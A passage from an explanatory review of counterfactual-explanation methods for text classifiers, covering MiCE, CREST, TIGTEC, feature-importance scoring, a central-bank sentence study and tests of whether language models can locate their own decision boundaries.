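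MiCE uses binary search to choose what share of the words to mask, between 0% and 55%. If masking 27.5% of the words produces a flip, the next share is 13.75%. If that fails, the next is about 20.6%. Four tries narrow the range to about 3.4 percentage points. When a whole round produces no flip, MiCE keeps the three versions that came closest and edits them again, for at most three rounds.

Fluency comes from T5, which fills each gap using the words on both sides and was trained on text from the same domain. Minimality comes from the gradient ranking and the search for a small share of words to mask. The labels also help keep edits small. When Ross and colleagues removed them from both stages, the edits to film reviews grew from 17.3% of the words to 36.9%, yet 99.4% of them still flipped the prediction. MiCE tries so many candidates that one nearly always flips the prediction, and the training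 mainly reduces the number of changes needed.

The search takes a lot of computation. The first round produces up to 60 candidates and each later round up to 180, and a film review took about 15 seconds on average. Even so, MiCE cannot guarantee that its edit is the smallest. Ross and colleagues describe a stricter standard that they did not meet, under which an edit is minimal only if no part of it would flip the prediction on its own.

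### Results on three tasks

The tasks were to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, sort newsgroup posts into six topics, and answer multiple-choice questions about reading passages from RACE, a collection of exam texts. The figures below are for an editor trained with the classifier's predictions as labels.

| Task | Flip rate | Edits ÷ original length | Fluency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
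| IMDB | 100% | 0.173 | 0.981 |
| Newsgroups | 99.2% | 0.261 | 0.968 |
| RACE | 91.5% | 0.331 | 0.981 |

The fluency ratio compares how well a language model predicts the words of the edited text and of the original. A value of 1 means the two are equally predictable, and the edited texts were slightly more predictable than the originals. However, the ratio was computed with the standard version of T5, and the editor was the same model with extra training, so T5 was likely to predict the editor's text well.

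A "minimal" edit can still change many words. In a 200-word review, an edit of 17.3% changes about 35 words, and on RACE the edits change a third of the passage.

Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with human edits on 76 film reviews that people had rewritten to reverse the verdict, keeping only cases in which the human edit also flipped the classifier. The human edits amounted to 14.9% of the words and MiCE's to 17.9%, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that the people had changed. The people were changing what the review meant, while MiCE was changing what one classifier predicted. The similar size of the edits is therefore weak evidence that MiCE edits as a person would, and nobody rated the two sets side by side.

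### A rating that outweighed the review

One of the published edits changes only the score in a favourable film review. The review praises the acting, calls the film "fun", and ends with 7/10. When MiCE changed the score to 4/10, the classifier's prediction switched to negative.

Each half of the edited review is fluent, but the combination is implausible, because few people would write that much praise and then give four out of ten. The edit is still informative, since it suggests that the classifier relies on the score and largely ignores the rest of the review. To check, Ross and colleagues took 902 of the smallest edits and looked for words that MiCE removed or inserted more often than their frequency in the reviews would predict. When the target was negative, the four most over-represented removals were 10/10, 8/10, 7/10 and 9. When the target was positive, 4/10 was the most over-represented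 removal, and 10 was among the top five insertions.

An appendix to the 2020 preprint *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* describes a test in which the researchers planted a fault in the training data. In 10% of the RACE training passages, they put the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence containing the right answer. The model trained on this data scored 84% on the test questions, the same as the ordinary model, so the problem could not be detected from accuracy. MiCE inserted the phrase in 17.2% of its edits. A method that only masks or highlights existing words could not have revealed the phrase in passages that lacked it. Ross and colleagues don't give the rate for the ordinary model, but the phrase is unlikely to appear often by chance.

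In one newsgroup post in the appendix, MiCE made a small, readable edit, replacing a baseball game in Chicago with a "Christian immersion". Other edits are harder to learn from. To move a post about the history of Shea Stadium in New York into a category that contains posts on atheism, MiCE changed team names throughout, so the post now mentions a stadium where the "Atheists played soccer back in the 70s". The sentence is grammatical, but nobody would write it, and a reader facing dozens of changes can't tell how many were needed to change the classifier's prediction.

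T5 was originally trained with about 15% of each text masked, and it sometimes produced faulty output when MiCE masked far more. Ross and colleagues handled this by merging neighbouring masked spans, keeping the usable parts of the output and restoring the original words elsewhere.

### What followed MiCE

Ross, the first author of MiCE, also worked on a successor, *CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023), which has no binary search. Instead, a separate network learns to select the words the prediction rests on, up to a fixed share of the text such as 30% or 50%, and a small T5 replaces them. The researchers compared MiCE and CREST with human editors on film reviews, using a second classifier to check whether each edited review expressed the intended verdict.

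| Edits made by | Second classifier agrees | Edit distance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.4% | 0.14 | 72.9 |
| MiCE, with its search | 72.1% | 0.20 | 76.7 |
| MiCE, 50% masked | 83.2% | 0.65 | 89.9 |
| CREST, 30% masked | 75.8% | 0.33 | 67.3 |
| CREST, 50% masked | 93.2% | 0.66 | 50.7 |

Agreement from a second classifier indicates whether a model other than the one being explained also registers the change. This differs from validity in the usual sense, which is measured on the explained classifier. More than a quarter of MiCE's searched edits failed this test. Treviso and colleagues conclude that strict minimality reduces quality, and it did for the programs. But people made the smallest edits, and the second classifier agreed with them as often as it did with CREST when CREST rewrote most heavily. Small, convincing edits therefore existed for these reviews, but the programs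 failed to find them.

Treviso and colleagues also asked four fluent English speakers to rate edits, two for the film reviews and two for a task on logical relations between sentences. The speakers rated the human edits as most natural and most successful at changing the label, followed by CREST's and then MiCE's. CREST's film reviews had scored better than the human ones on GPT-2 perplexity. Both programs masked 50% of the words in this study, so the speakers did not rate MiCE's smaller edits.

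*Counterfactual Explanations for Domain Specific NLP Systems*, a master's thesis by Benoit Cea (2026), directly extends MiCE to other languages. Cea suggests that few people had built on MiCE partly because its code depended on a software library that its maintainers had abandoned. He rewrote the code, replaced T5 with small models, one of them multilingual, and applied the method to Chilean tweets that may contain hate speech and to Spanish radiology reports. A radiology report can mention several findings, so there is no single "other label" to aim for, and the program tries to reverse one finding, such as the presence of nodules.

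Flip rates were above 99% on the tweets and between 85.6% and 99.7% on the radiology reports, depending on the settings. Benoit Cea reports smaller edits than the original MiCE on film reviews, 0.133 against 0.173, but his distance is measured in characters and the original in words, so the comparison doesn't show an improvement.

The edited radiology reports were less fluent than the originals, with average perplexity rising from 166 to between 310 and 364. One edit replaced "coronarios" (coronary) with "costarios", which is not a Spanish word. The perplexity averages are unstable, though. For one setting on film reviews, the average was 71 with a sample of 100 texts and 319 with 1,000. No radiologist assessed the edits, and Benoit Cea lists expert evaluation as future work.

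Other work uses prompts instead of masks. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) prompts language models to identify the important words and change them, with the instruction "Do not make any unnecessary changes". This instruction requests minimal edits, but no search enforces them. *Macro* still treats the trade-off between validity and minimality as a problem to reduce through further training.

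### TIGTEC: one word at a time

*TIGTEC* keeps the masking but replaces a single word at each step. It ranks words by importance, masks one of the most important, and has a BERT model propose 50 words for the gap. It then gives each resulting text x′ a cost:

cost(x′) = α × d(x, x′) − p(target label | x′)

Here p is the probability the classifier gives the target label, and d is a distance in meaning, equal to half of 1 minus the embedding similarity. The weight α was 0.3 for film reviews. The formula gives a low value to a text when p is high and the meaning has stayed close to the original. The search continues from the text with the lowest value so far, and accepts a counterfactual once p reaches 0.65, a little beyond the decision boundary.

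On 1,000 short film reviews, TIGTEC changed 4.2% of the words and MiCE changed 18%. For an average review of 57 tokens (words or pieces of words), that means two or three changes for TIGTEC and about ten for MiCE. TIGTEC succeeded slightly less often, 98.2% of the time against 99.6%. Perplexity rose by 25% over the original for TIGTEC and by 35% for MiCE, whose fluency had looked better when scored by T5, a model related to its own editor. The comparison favours TIGTEC somewhat, because its developers tuned it on film reviews and scored the closest of three attempts, while MiCE had only one attempt.

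A third program, CLOSS, changed only 2.3% of the words but raised perplexity by 47%. Polyjuice changed 72% of the words and raised perplexity by 9%, though it flipped only 61% of the predictions. These two extremes show the usual conflict between small edits and fluent text, but TIGTEC did better than MiCE on both size and perplexity, so a better search can improve both at once.

TIGTEC doesn't always find a short edit. On film synopses that a classifier labeled as horror or comedy, its edits were about twice as large and it succeeded in 88.4% of cases.

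### Scoring each substitution

One way to handle a counterfactual with many changes is to keep them all and tell the reader which ones mattered. *Enhancing textual counterfactual explanation intelligibility through Counterfactual Feature Importance* (Bhan, Chesneau and colleagues, 2023) scores each substitution by how much it contributes to the flip. Unchanged words score zero. A display can then highlight only the words with high scores. *iFlip* instead uses word-importance scores as feedback to a language model that is revising an edit.

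Bhan and colleagues offer two ways of computing the score. The first uses integrated gradients, an existing technique for dividing a change in a model's output among its inputs. Let e be the word vectors of the original and e′ those of the counterfactual. The score of substitution i is:

score(i) = (e′ᵢ − eᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢ f(e + t(e′ − e)) dt

The program gradually moves all the word vectors simultaneously from the original text (t = 0) to the counterfactual (t = 1). For each word, it averages how sensitive the classifier's output f is to that word along the way, then multiplies this average by the distance the word's vector moved to get the word's score. If the calculation is exact, the scores add up to the total change in the output. This method works for a counterfactual from any source, but it requires access to the classifier's gradients. Bhan and colleagues also point out that the intermediate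 points may not correspond to real text. There is usually no word halfway between the vectors for "crap" and "world", so the classifier is again responding to input unlike its training data.

The second version takes the scores from TIGTEC's search. Each step replaced one word, so that replacement's score is the cost before the step minus the cost after it. If a replacement raises the target's probability from 0.2 to 0.6 and the distance by 0.02, its score is 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.394. In practice, the score is almost entirely the gain in probability, because the distance term comes to about 0.005 for the whole edit at the average similarity that TIGTEC reached on film reviews. This version needs no extra computation and uses only texts that the search produced, but it requires a generator that works in steps. Bhan and colleagues say that MiCE's search could also supply such scores.

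### Nine substitutions, three of them important

Their main example is a scathing review whose author jokes about making a film next weekend. TIGTEC made nine substitutions before the classifier called it positive. The first, "oh" to "no", left the cost almost unchanged. Three others account for most of the drop:

- "crap" became "world", which had the largest effect and brought the text over the acceptance threshold
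- "sucked" became "deserves"
- "looks" became "kind"

The scores let a reader concentrate on three pairs of words instead of guessing whether changes such as "film" to "movie" had any influence. Two of the three pairs make obvious sense because they remove an insult.

The scores do not make the edited review more plausible. Its writer hopes that "the makers of this world have day jobs because this movie deserves it", but still ends by calling the film "total crap" and asking who allows such things to be released. Any person would label the review negative, so it is closer to an adversarial example than to a favourable review. The explanation shows that the classifier can label a text positive despite a plain insult at the end, but highlighting three words near the middle may distract the reader from this.

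The scores also don't establish that the three substitutions would have been enough on their own. Someone could check by undoing the other six and running the classifier again. If the prediction stayed positive, a three-word edit would be simpler to show the reader and closer to the strict standard of minimality that MiCE could not meet. It is feasible to test all 510 smaller combinations of nine substitutions, but 35 substitutions have more than 34 billion, so a typical MiCE edit requires some form of scoring or selective pruning.

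Bhan and colleagues also add up the scores for each pair of words across a whole collection of reviews. The pairs with the highest totals include "best" and "worst", "good" and "bad", and "liked" and "hated". Adding the scores instead of averaging them gives more weight to common substitutions, on the assumption that rare ones are less informative about the classifier. These totals are less affected by chance in any one search than the highlighting in a single review is.

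### The two scores often disagree

Bhan and colleagues computed both versions for 982 film reviews and 419 film synopses, leaving out counterfactuals with only one substitution, and compared how the two versions ranked the substitutions. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.26 on reviews and 0.42 on synopses. Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how many pairs of substitutions both versions put in the same order, was 0.21 on reviews and 0.53 on synopses. If there are no ties, 0.21 means that the two versions agree on which of two substitutions matters more about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

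They print both rankings for a synopsis about zombies:

| Substitution | Rank by integrated gradients | Rank by drop in cost |
|---|---|---|
| zombie → super | 1 | 4 |
| apocalypse → smashvillpower | 2 | 2 |
| zombie → superman | 3 | 1 |
| zombies → villains | 4 | 6 |
| zombies → thugs | 5 | 5 |
| the → for | 6 | 8 |
| begins → was | 7 | 7 |
| a → with | 8 | 3 |
| senses → self | 9 | 9 |

The correlation here is about 0.62, well above the reported figure for either dataset. Even so, a display that highlighted the top three edits would include the change from "a" to "with" under one version but not the other. A reader of the first display might conclude that the classifier relies on function words.

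The two versions will inevitably disagree in some cases, because they assign credit differently when the effect of one substitution depends on another. Suppose a classifier's positive score is a × b, where a and b each go from 0 to 1 as one of two words changes. Neither change alone raises the score. Integrated gradients move both together and give each a score of 0.5. The step-by-step version gives 0 to the word changed first and 1 to the word changed second, so reversing the order swaps the scores. The high score for changing "crap" to "world" may likewise depend partly on the substitutions made before it.

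Bhan and colleagues describe the two versions as complementary. That is reasonable for a researcher who can investigate where they differ, but less helpful to someone who sees only one set of highlights and takes it as the reason for the prediction. Neither version has been checked against a known answer, as MiCE was with its planted phrase, so the low correlations don't show which one to believe. Words that both versions highlight would be a safer guide, though the two could still share an error.

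Bhan and colleagues assert that counterfactuals with many changes are hard to understand and that the scores make them easier, but they did not test either claim with users, and they say that only an evaluation with people could confirm the benefit. *TIGTEC* makes a similar admission about its automatic measures. Ross and colleagues used edits written by people but did not ask anyone to interpret MiCE's edits. In Treviso and colleagues' study, four readers rated the edited texts but did not have to work out anything about a classifier.

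## Counterfactual central-bank sentences judged by lay readers and central-bank staff

Investors study the Federal Reserve's statements for hints about interest rates. A sentence that points to tighter policy is *hawkish*, and one that points to looser policy is *dovish*. In *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025) used three programs to alter such sentences to change whether a classifier labeled them hawkish, dovish or neutral. They then asked people to rate the altered sentences. Some raters worked at central banks, so they could spot errors in content that other readers would miss.

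The paper grew out of a longer master's thesis, Dobiczek's *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification* (2024). According to the thesis, the classifier labels 71% of test sentences correctly. Half of those sentences are neutral, so always answering "neutral" would be correct about 50% of the time.

The researchers gave each of the 494 test sentences a random target label. Each program wrote five versions of each sentence, and the researchers kept the one that the classifier assigned to the target label with the most confidence. If the classifier assigned none of the five to the target label, they picked one at random, so some of the explanations did not get the target label.

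### How PPLM and RELITC alter a sentence

One of the programs was Polyjuice, the sentence editor based on GPT-2. The other two were PPLM and RELITC.

PPLM (Plug and Play Language Model) was not designed for explanations. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, wanted GPT-2 to write on a chosen topic or in a chosen mood without retraining it. Given the opening "The potato" and the attribute "negative", their program continues "is a pretty bad idea". It combines two models:

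p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)

Here p(x) is GPT-2's probability for the text x, and p(a | x) is the probability, according to a small extra classifier, that the text has attribute a. PPLM repeats three steps for every token:

1. The small classifier estimates p(a | x) from GPT-2's internal representation of the text so far.
2. PPLM shifts that representation, usually in three to ten small steps, in the direction that raises the estimate.
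3. GPT-2 computes new probabilities for the next token from the shifted representation, and PPLM draws one.

Steering only towards the attribute soon produces text that the small classifier scores as having the attribute but that reads as nonsense, much like an adversarial example. PPLM therefore also penalises departures from the probabilities GPT-2 would give without steering.

PPLM continues the opening of a sentence without taking the rest of the original into account, so it easily changes the subject. In this study it also stopped after 25 tokens, whether or not it had finished a sentence. It was only weakly linked to the classifier being explained, because Dobiczek trained a separate small classifier on the same labelled sentences to steer it. The classifier being explained only helped to choose among the five versions PPLM produced.

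*Relevance-based Infilling for Natural Language Counterfactuals* (Betti, Abrate and colleagues, 2023) introduces RELITC. Like MiCE, RELITC masks the words that matter most to the classifier and refills the gaps to suit the target label. It uses a specially trained BERT model to fill them.

The main difference from MiCE is the order of filling. MiCE's editor works from left to right, whereas RELITC starts with the gap about which BERT is most certain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, summed over all the words w that could fill the gap:

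H = − Σ p(w) log p(w)

If one word has probability 0.9 and another 0.1, H is about 0.33. If ten words are equally likely, it is about 2.30. After RELITC fills one gap, it recalculates the word probabilities for the other, using the new word as context. In an example from the thesis, it masks "projected" and "grow" in "Household spending was projected to grow". It fills the second gap first, with "decrease", and then fills the other with "predicted". Betti and colleagues found that filling gaps in this order produced more fluent text than filling them from left to right, especially in long texts. RELITC also made fewer changes than MiCE and took less time.

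### The ratings

For the first round, Dobiczek and colleagues recruited native English speakers from Britain and the United States to rate the fluency of altered sentences from 1 to 5 without knowing the labels. Three programs each altered the same 100 sentences, and each altered version received five ratings, for a total of 1,500.

Nine employees of three central banks then rated the fluency and plausibility of fifteen altered texts, which were based on five of the 100 sentences. Each text received five ratings. The staff knew the original and target labels.

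In the table, edit distance (scaled for length), flip rate and perplexity cover the whole test set.

| Program | Edit distance | Flip rate | Perplexity | Lay fluency, 100 sentences | Lay fluency, the staff's 5 | Staff fluency | Staff plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELITC | 0.14 | 74% | 101 | 3.43 | 3.96 | 3.90 | 2.12 |
| Polyjuice | 0.31 | 34% | 91 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.45 | 2.45 |
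| PPLM | 0.69 | 51% | 37 | 2.86 | 2.48 | 2.26 | 1.83 |

RELITC made the smallest edits, and both groups rated its texts the most fluent, but its fluency lead over Polyjuice on the full hundred sentences was a negligible 0.03. The staff saw five sentences that happened to suit RELITC, but still found its texts less plausible than Polyjuice's. No program reached 2.5 for plausibility, on a scale where 3 meant "sufficient".

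The two groups' average fluency scores for the same five sentences never differed by more than 0.22. Dobiczek and colleagues take this as a sign that lay readers can judge fluency even in a specialist field.

The plausibility question was demanding because it required a text to resemble real sentences from the field, express the sentiment of the target label, and contain only changes that fit the field. The finance experts in Yang and colleagues' study gave much higher scores, but they judged mainly grammar and comprehension. RELITC would probably have done well on those criteria too, given its fluency score of 3.90.

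The definition also combines two problems. A text could score badly because nobody at the Fed would write it, or because it read like a real Fed sentence but did not sound dovish. Only the first problem makes a text implausible as something a person might write. The second may come from a classifier error. If a classifier that is wrong on 29% of sentences switches to "dovish" after an edit that leaves the meaning neutral, the explanation has revealed a weakness in the classifier, but an economist following the instructions would still give it a low score.

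The comparison between Polyjuice and RELITC rests on only five sentences. Their average plausibility scores differ by 0.33, and the scores varied enough between sentences that the standard error of that difference is about 0.34, so another five sentences could easily have reversed the programs' order. The low scores of RELITC and PPLM are more reliable, because both programs scored low on all five sentences with little variation. Neither group answered questions about the classifier, so the ratings do not show whether implausible texts reduced anyone's trust in it.

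### What the central-bank staff objected to

One of the sentences is a long instruction to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York about its market transactions. It ends with the statement that the latest information "suggests that the expansion in economic activity is still robust". The original label was neutral, and the target label for the counterfactual was dovish.

| Program | Altered passage | Objections from staff |
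|---|---|---|
| Polyjuice | "the information was not suggests that the expansion in economic activity…" | The grammar is wrong, and the message is impossible to understand |
| PPLM | "execute transactions in securities that are not covered by the exchange act" | The meaning is completely different, and the link to the state of the economy is gone |
| RELITC | "suggests that the impact of the response is still robust" | The phrase is too vague to carry a signal |

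RELITC replaced only four words and kept the sentence grammatical, but the sentence includes no mention of a response, so the reader cannot tell what is robust. Polyjuice's version is ungrammatical, but one rater thought it sounded a bit more dovish.

The staff wrote 50 comments in all. In more than half of those on Polyjuice, they complained that the changes were irrelevant, often because the tone had stayed the same. They pointed out grammatical errors or a complete change of subject in others. In one such change of subject shown in the thesis, a sentence about long-term unemployment became a count of "members" in successive years.

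Raters complained mainly that PPLM left sentences unfinished. PPLM also misused economic vocabulary, and one rater found it odd to call something "subdued" when it stood at a three-year high. RELITC's texts contained technical terms that were factually wrong or contradicted the rest of the sentence. In three comments, raters suggested that a text had moved towards the wrong label.

A shorter example from the thesis shows how a single technical word can spoil an edit. The task was to turn the dovish sentence "Market-based measures of inflation compensation remained low" into a hawkish one. Inflation compensation is the extra return that investors demand for expected inflation and for the risk that inflation will be higher than expected. Polyjuice changed "low" to "high", as an economist might. RELITC changed "compensation" to "unemployment", which produced the meaningless phrase "inflation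 unemployment".

RELITC is prone to this mistake because it replaces the words that matter most to the classifier, which in these sentences are probably often technical terms, and it was trained on fewer than 2,000 sentences. Polyjuice chose its positions at random in this study and had no training on central-bank texts, so it was less likely to put a technical term in the wrong place. Dobiczek and colleagues think this explains its higher plausibility score. The same behavior probably contributes to its low flip rate, since an edit that doesn't change the economic content is less likely to change the classifier's prediction.

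### Edit size, perplexity and the ratings

Dobiczek and colleagues also calculated how closely the automatic measures followed the ratings. The table gives the correlations for two of them.

| Rating | Correlation with edit distance | Correlation with perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Lay fluency | −0.21 | −0.06 |
| Staff fluency | −0.56 | 0.12 |
| Staff plausibility | −0.12 | 0.32 |

Only the two correlations between edit distance and fluency are statistically significant. Larger edits tended to have lower fluency, and a second distance measure, based on grammatical structure, gave nearly the same result.

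This does not establish that making an edit larger makes it read worse. The link was no longer significant for any program when Dobiczek analyzed each one separately, so the overall correlation comes largely from differences between the programs. PPLM made the largest edits and was also the program that broke off mid-sentence, and raters were told to count unfinished sentences against fluency. PPLM might score much better if it finished its sentences, even if its edits stayed just as large.

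Better perplexity did not mean better fluency either. PPLM had by far the best perplexity but the worst fluency ratings. It favours likely continuations, which lowers perplexity, but a predictable sentence can still be unfinished or off the subject. PPLM's score may also have benefited because GPT-2 wrote its texts and a larger version of GPT-2 scored them, though PPLM still had the best perplexity when the researchers used OPT, a language model from a different family. Similarly, CounterfactualGAN had the best perplexity in Delaunay and colleagues' comparison, which was hard to reconcile with its printed output.

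The evidence against using perplexity as a stand-in for lay readers' fluency ratings is fairly strong, because it comes from 300 altered texts. The evidence on plausibility is much weaker, because it comes from only fifteen. None of the six automatic measures correlated significantly with plausibility, but with so few texts a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link. In this small sample, texts with higher perplexity tended to receive higher plausibility ratings, the opposite of what researchers assume when they use perplexity as a stand-in for plausibility.

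### The comparison with CEval

Dobiczek and colleagues note that their result on edit size differs from the one in *CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024), a benchmark for programs that write counterfactual texts. They attribute the difference to subject matter, because in more general fields "a wider range of simple changes might still pass as plausible". For example, a writer can praise a film in many more ways than they can correctly describe inflation compensation.

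The two studies also differ in how the texts were rated. For *CEval*, Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score the texts from 1 to 5 and checked its scores against those of a second language model, Mistral-7B. The only human participants were the crowd workers and experts who rewrote 488 film reviews to reverse the verdict. The table shows the average number of tokens changed and GPT-3.5's fluency scores.

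| Writer | Tokens changed | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 24 | 2.92 |
| Experts | 28 | 2.99 |
| MiCE | 39 | 2.79 |
| LLAMA-2 | 59 | 3.13 |
| GBDA | 64 | 2.37 |
| CREST | 75 | 2.33 |

GBDA is an adversarial attack with added penalties for unnatural text, and LLAMA-2 is a general language model given a simple prompt. In *CEval*, smaller edits generally scored higher among the methods other than LLAMA-2, much as in the central-bank study. LLAMA-2 edited heavily and still came first.

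The simplest explanation is that LLAMA-2 writes better than the older programs, so its larger edits damage the grammar less. The scoring may also have favoured it, since GPT-3.5 rated LLAMA-2's reviews above those written by people. Nguyen and colleagues suggest further research into whether language models are biased as judges. The difference in subject matter could still play a part, but Dobiczek and colleagues' explanation is about which changes seem plausible, while the results that differ are about fluency.

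### A GPT-4o generator with no link to the classifier

Dobiczek and colleagues also built a generator from a stronger language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt contains a few sentences with the original label, a few with the target label, the sentence to alter, and an instruction to make no more than five changes. On the same 25 test sentences, this generator flipped 88% of the predictions and RELITC flipped 80%. The generator's edits were more than twice as large as RELITC's, with an average distance of 0.29 compared with 0.13.

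The printed examples read well. In one, GPT-4o changes the Fed committee members' belief that the risks "remained weighted toward rising inflation" to a belief that they "were balanced", which is normal central-bank language. No central-bank staff rated these texts, however, so their plausibility is the researchers' own impression.

The generator, GPT-4o, has no information about how the classifier works, which makes its sentences weaker as explanations. It writes typical neutral or dovish sentences, and would write the same ones for any other classifier with the same labels. The classifier is used only afterwards, to check and select the results.

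Another printed example shows how two classifiers that work differently could get the same explanation. The original describes inflation as running at "a fairly low rate" and likely to "edge down a little further". GPT-4o changed the rate to "stable" and wrote that it "might fluctuate somewhat". One classifier might call the original dovish only because of the word "low", and another only because of "edge down". The new version removes both phrases, so it could flip both predictions. A program that tested smaller edits on each classifier could stop after changing "low" for the first and "edge down" for the second.

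Programs guided by the classifier tend to leave text that a human editor would fix. In one film review from *CEval*, every program and human editor replaced the insults "terrible" and "trash". LLAMA-2 and the human editors also changed "screwed up", but MiCE and CREST left it in place. Nguyen and colleagues count this against the two programs because it makes the review incoherent. But the result is useful to someone studying the classifier, because the prediction flipped with the insult still there. Similarly, MiCE's change from 7/10 to 4/10 produced an odd review but showed that the classifier relied on the score.

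Dobiczek and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility, but their automatic faithfulness score cannot measure it. The GPT-4o generator scored highest even though it had no input from the classifier, which they attribute to the score's heavy dependence on the flip rate. In the main experiment, the three programs also rank in the same order on the faithfulness score and the flip rate. Dobiczek and colleagues conclude that the success of programs that avoid specialist words suggests faithfulness can matter as much as plausibility. This is hard to follow, because Polyjuice, the program they have in mind, had the lowest faithfulness score of the three.

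An edit can be both plausible and easy to follow. Changing "low" to "high" in the sentence about inflation compensation reads naturally, and if it flips the prediction, it also shows the reader which word was enough to do so. Better sentences from a more capable language model would not make large rewrites easier to follow, but someone could undo the changes one at a time and see when the prediction flips back. In three of the 25 cases, the classifier did not give the GPT-4o generator's new text the target label. If an economist would have given it that label, the classifier has probably missed something.

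## Language models that explain their own decisions: edits that are too large or too small

In the central-bank study, GPT-4o wrote readable sentences without any information about the classifier. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, tested a similar arrangement on a larger scale. They used five programs to explain BERT-based classifiers, with 1,000 texts for each of two tasks. One task was to label short sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other, QNLI, was to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a given question.

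Two of the programs were prompts for GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model. The simple prompt asks for a counterfactual. The guided prompt first asks which words matter, then asks for changes to a few of them. The table gives median perplexity, measured with GPT-2.

| Program | Flip rate, reviews | Perplexity, reviews | Flip rate, QNLI | Perplexity, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 96% | 489 | 99% | 102 |
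| HotFlip | 63% | 653 | 88% | 132 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 139 | 39% | 80 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, simple | 88% | 277 | 42% | 69 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, guided | 85% | 312 | 26% | 80 |

GPT-4-Turbo's edits had lower perplexity than those of CLOSS, which uses the classifier's gradients to replace words. They flipped most predictions on reviews but failed to flip most on QNLI. McAleese and Keane suggest that a program can't always identify which words matter to a classifier without seeing its gradients. CLOSS also searches through many candidates, while GPT-4-Turbo had one attempt. Reversing a review's verdict will flip almost any sentiment classifier's prediction, whereas a QNLI classifier may respond to cues that are hard to guess without access to it.

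A user can ask a language model to label a text and then ask what would have changed its answer. The reply is a *self-generated counterfactual explanation*, since it explains the model's own decision rather than another system's. The explanation is reliable only if the model can predict how it would label a text it has not yet seen.

### Finding the true nearest flip

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would have changed the prediction, and the model replies that it would have predicted low risk if the pressure had been 110.

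A person can check validity by entering the altered patient's details in a new conversation, where the earlier answer can't influence the model. Minimality is harder to check, because free text allows too many possible inputs for anyone to be sure of finding the smallest edit that changes the model's answer.

Mayne and colleagues solved this problem with small tables that contain every permitted combination of values:

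- **Income:** age and education, 1,920 combinations. The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000.
- **House prices:** area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, 1,600 combinations. The model predicts whether a house costs more than $1.5 million.
- **Heart disease:** age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, 1,936 combinations. The model predicts whether a person has the disease.

A template turns each row into a short text, with lines such as "The number of bedrooms is: 3". The model labels every row, which reveals its complete decision boundary. The researchers can then look up whether any edit flips the prediction and which of those edits is smallest. The model's accuracy on house prices doesn't matter, because the explanation is about the model's answers.

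To measure distance they used *Gower's distance*. It divides the change in each feature by that feature's full range, then averages over all p features:

d(z, z′) = (1/p) Σ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / rangeₖ

*Excess distance* is how much further the model's edit goes than it needed to:

excess distance = d(original, model's edit) − d(original, nearest flip)

Suppose a model prices a house below $1.5 million, and the house has 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors. The map shows that the nearest house the model prices at $1.5 million or more has 4,500 square feet and is otherwise the same. Areas range from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so the change in area is 1,500/9,500, or about 0.16. The other three features don't change, so the distance, which is the average over all four, is 0.04.

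Suppose the model's own counterfactual is the largest house in the table, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. The four changes are 0.74, 0.50, 0.67 and 0.67, which average 0.64. The excess distance is 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.60, so the model overshot by 60% of the greatest possible distance between two houses.

### Two prompts and two kinds of error

The study covered seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3, an OpenAI model that works through intermediate steps before answering. After each prediction, the researchers tried two prompts in separate continuations of the conversation. In the *unconstrained* prompt, they asked the model to revise the data so that it would have given the other answer. In the *minimal* prompt, they asked for the smallest change that would do this, landing "just the other side of your internal decision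 boundary", and explained how to calculate Gower's distance. Both prompts listed the permitted values.

The averages in the table cover all seven models, and the excess distances cover valid edits only.

| Data | Prompt | Average validity | o3 validity | o3 excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unconstrained | 97% | 100% | 0.16 |
| Income | Minimal | 36% | 50% | 0.02 |
| House prices | Unconstrained | 96% | 100% | 0.42 |
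| House prices | Minimal | 20% | 40% | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | Unconstrained | 98% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Heart disease | Minimal | 27% | 32% | 0.02 |

With the unconstrained prompt, o3's edits always flipped its prediction but were much larger than needed. When the task was to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, o3's edit used the largest house in the table in 46% of cases. On the heart data, 34% of its edits went to the maximum or minimum point. The income data have no such obvious extreme because earnings don't simply rise with age, and Llama's edits often used an age between 30 and 50 and a bachelor's degree.

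With the minimal prompt, most edits were too small to change the model's decision. The highest validity, the share of edits that did change it, was 67%, by Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the income dataset. On average, models found the smallest edit that would change their decision for 14.9% of inputs, compared with 2.9% under the unconstrained prompt, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

The tiny excess distances under the minimal prompt are not good evidence that the models could locate their decision boundaries. Mayne and colleagues point out that the small edits worked when the original input was already close to the boundary. A rule that always added 500 square feet, using no information about the model, would have an excess distance of zero whenever it worked, because no smaller edit is possible. It would fail for every house that needed a larger change.

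### What each error does to a reader

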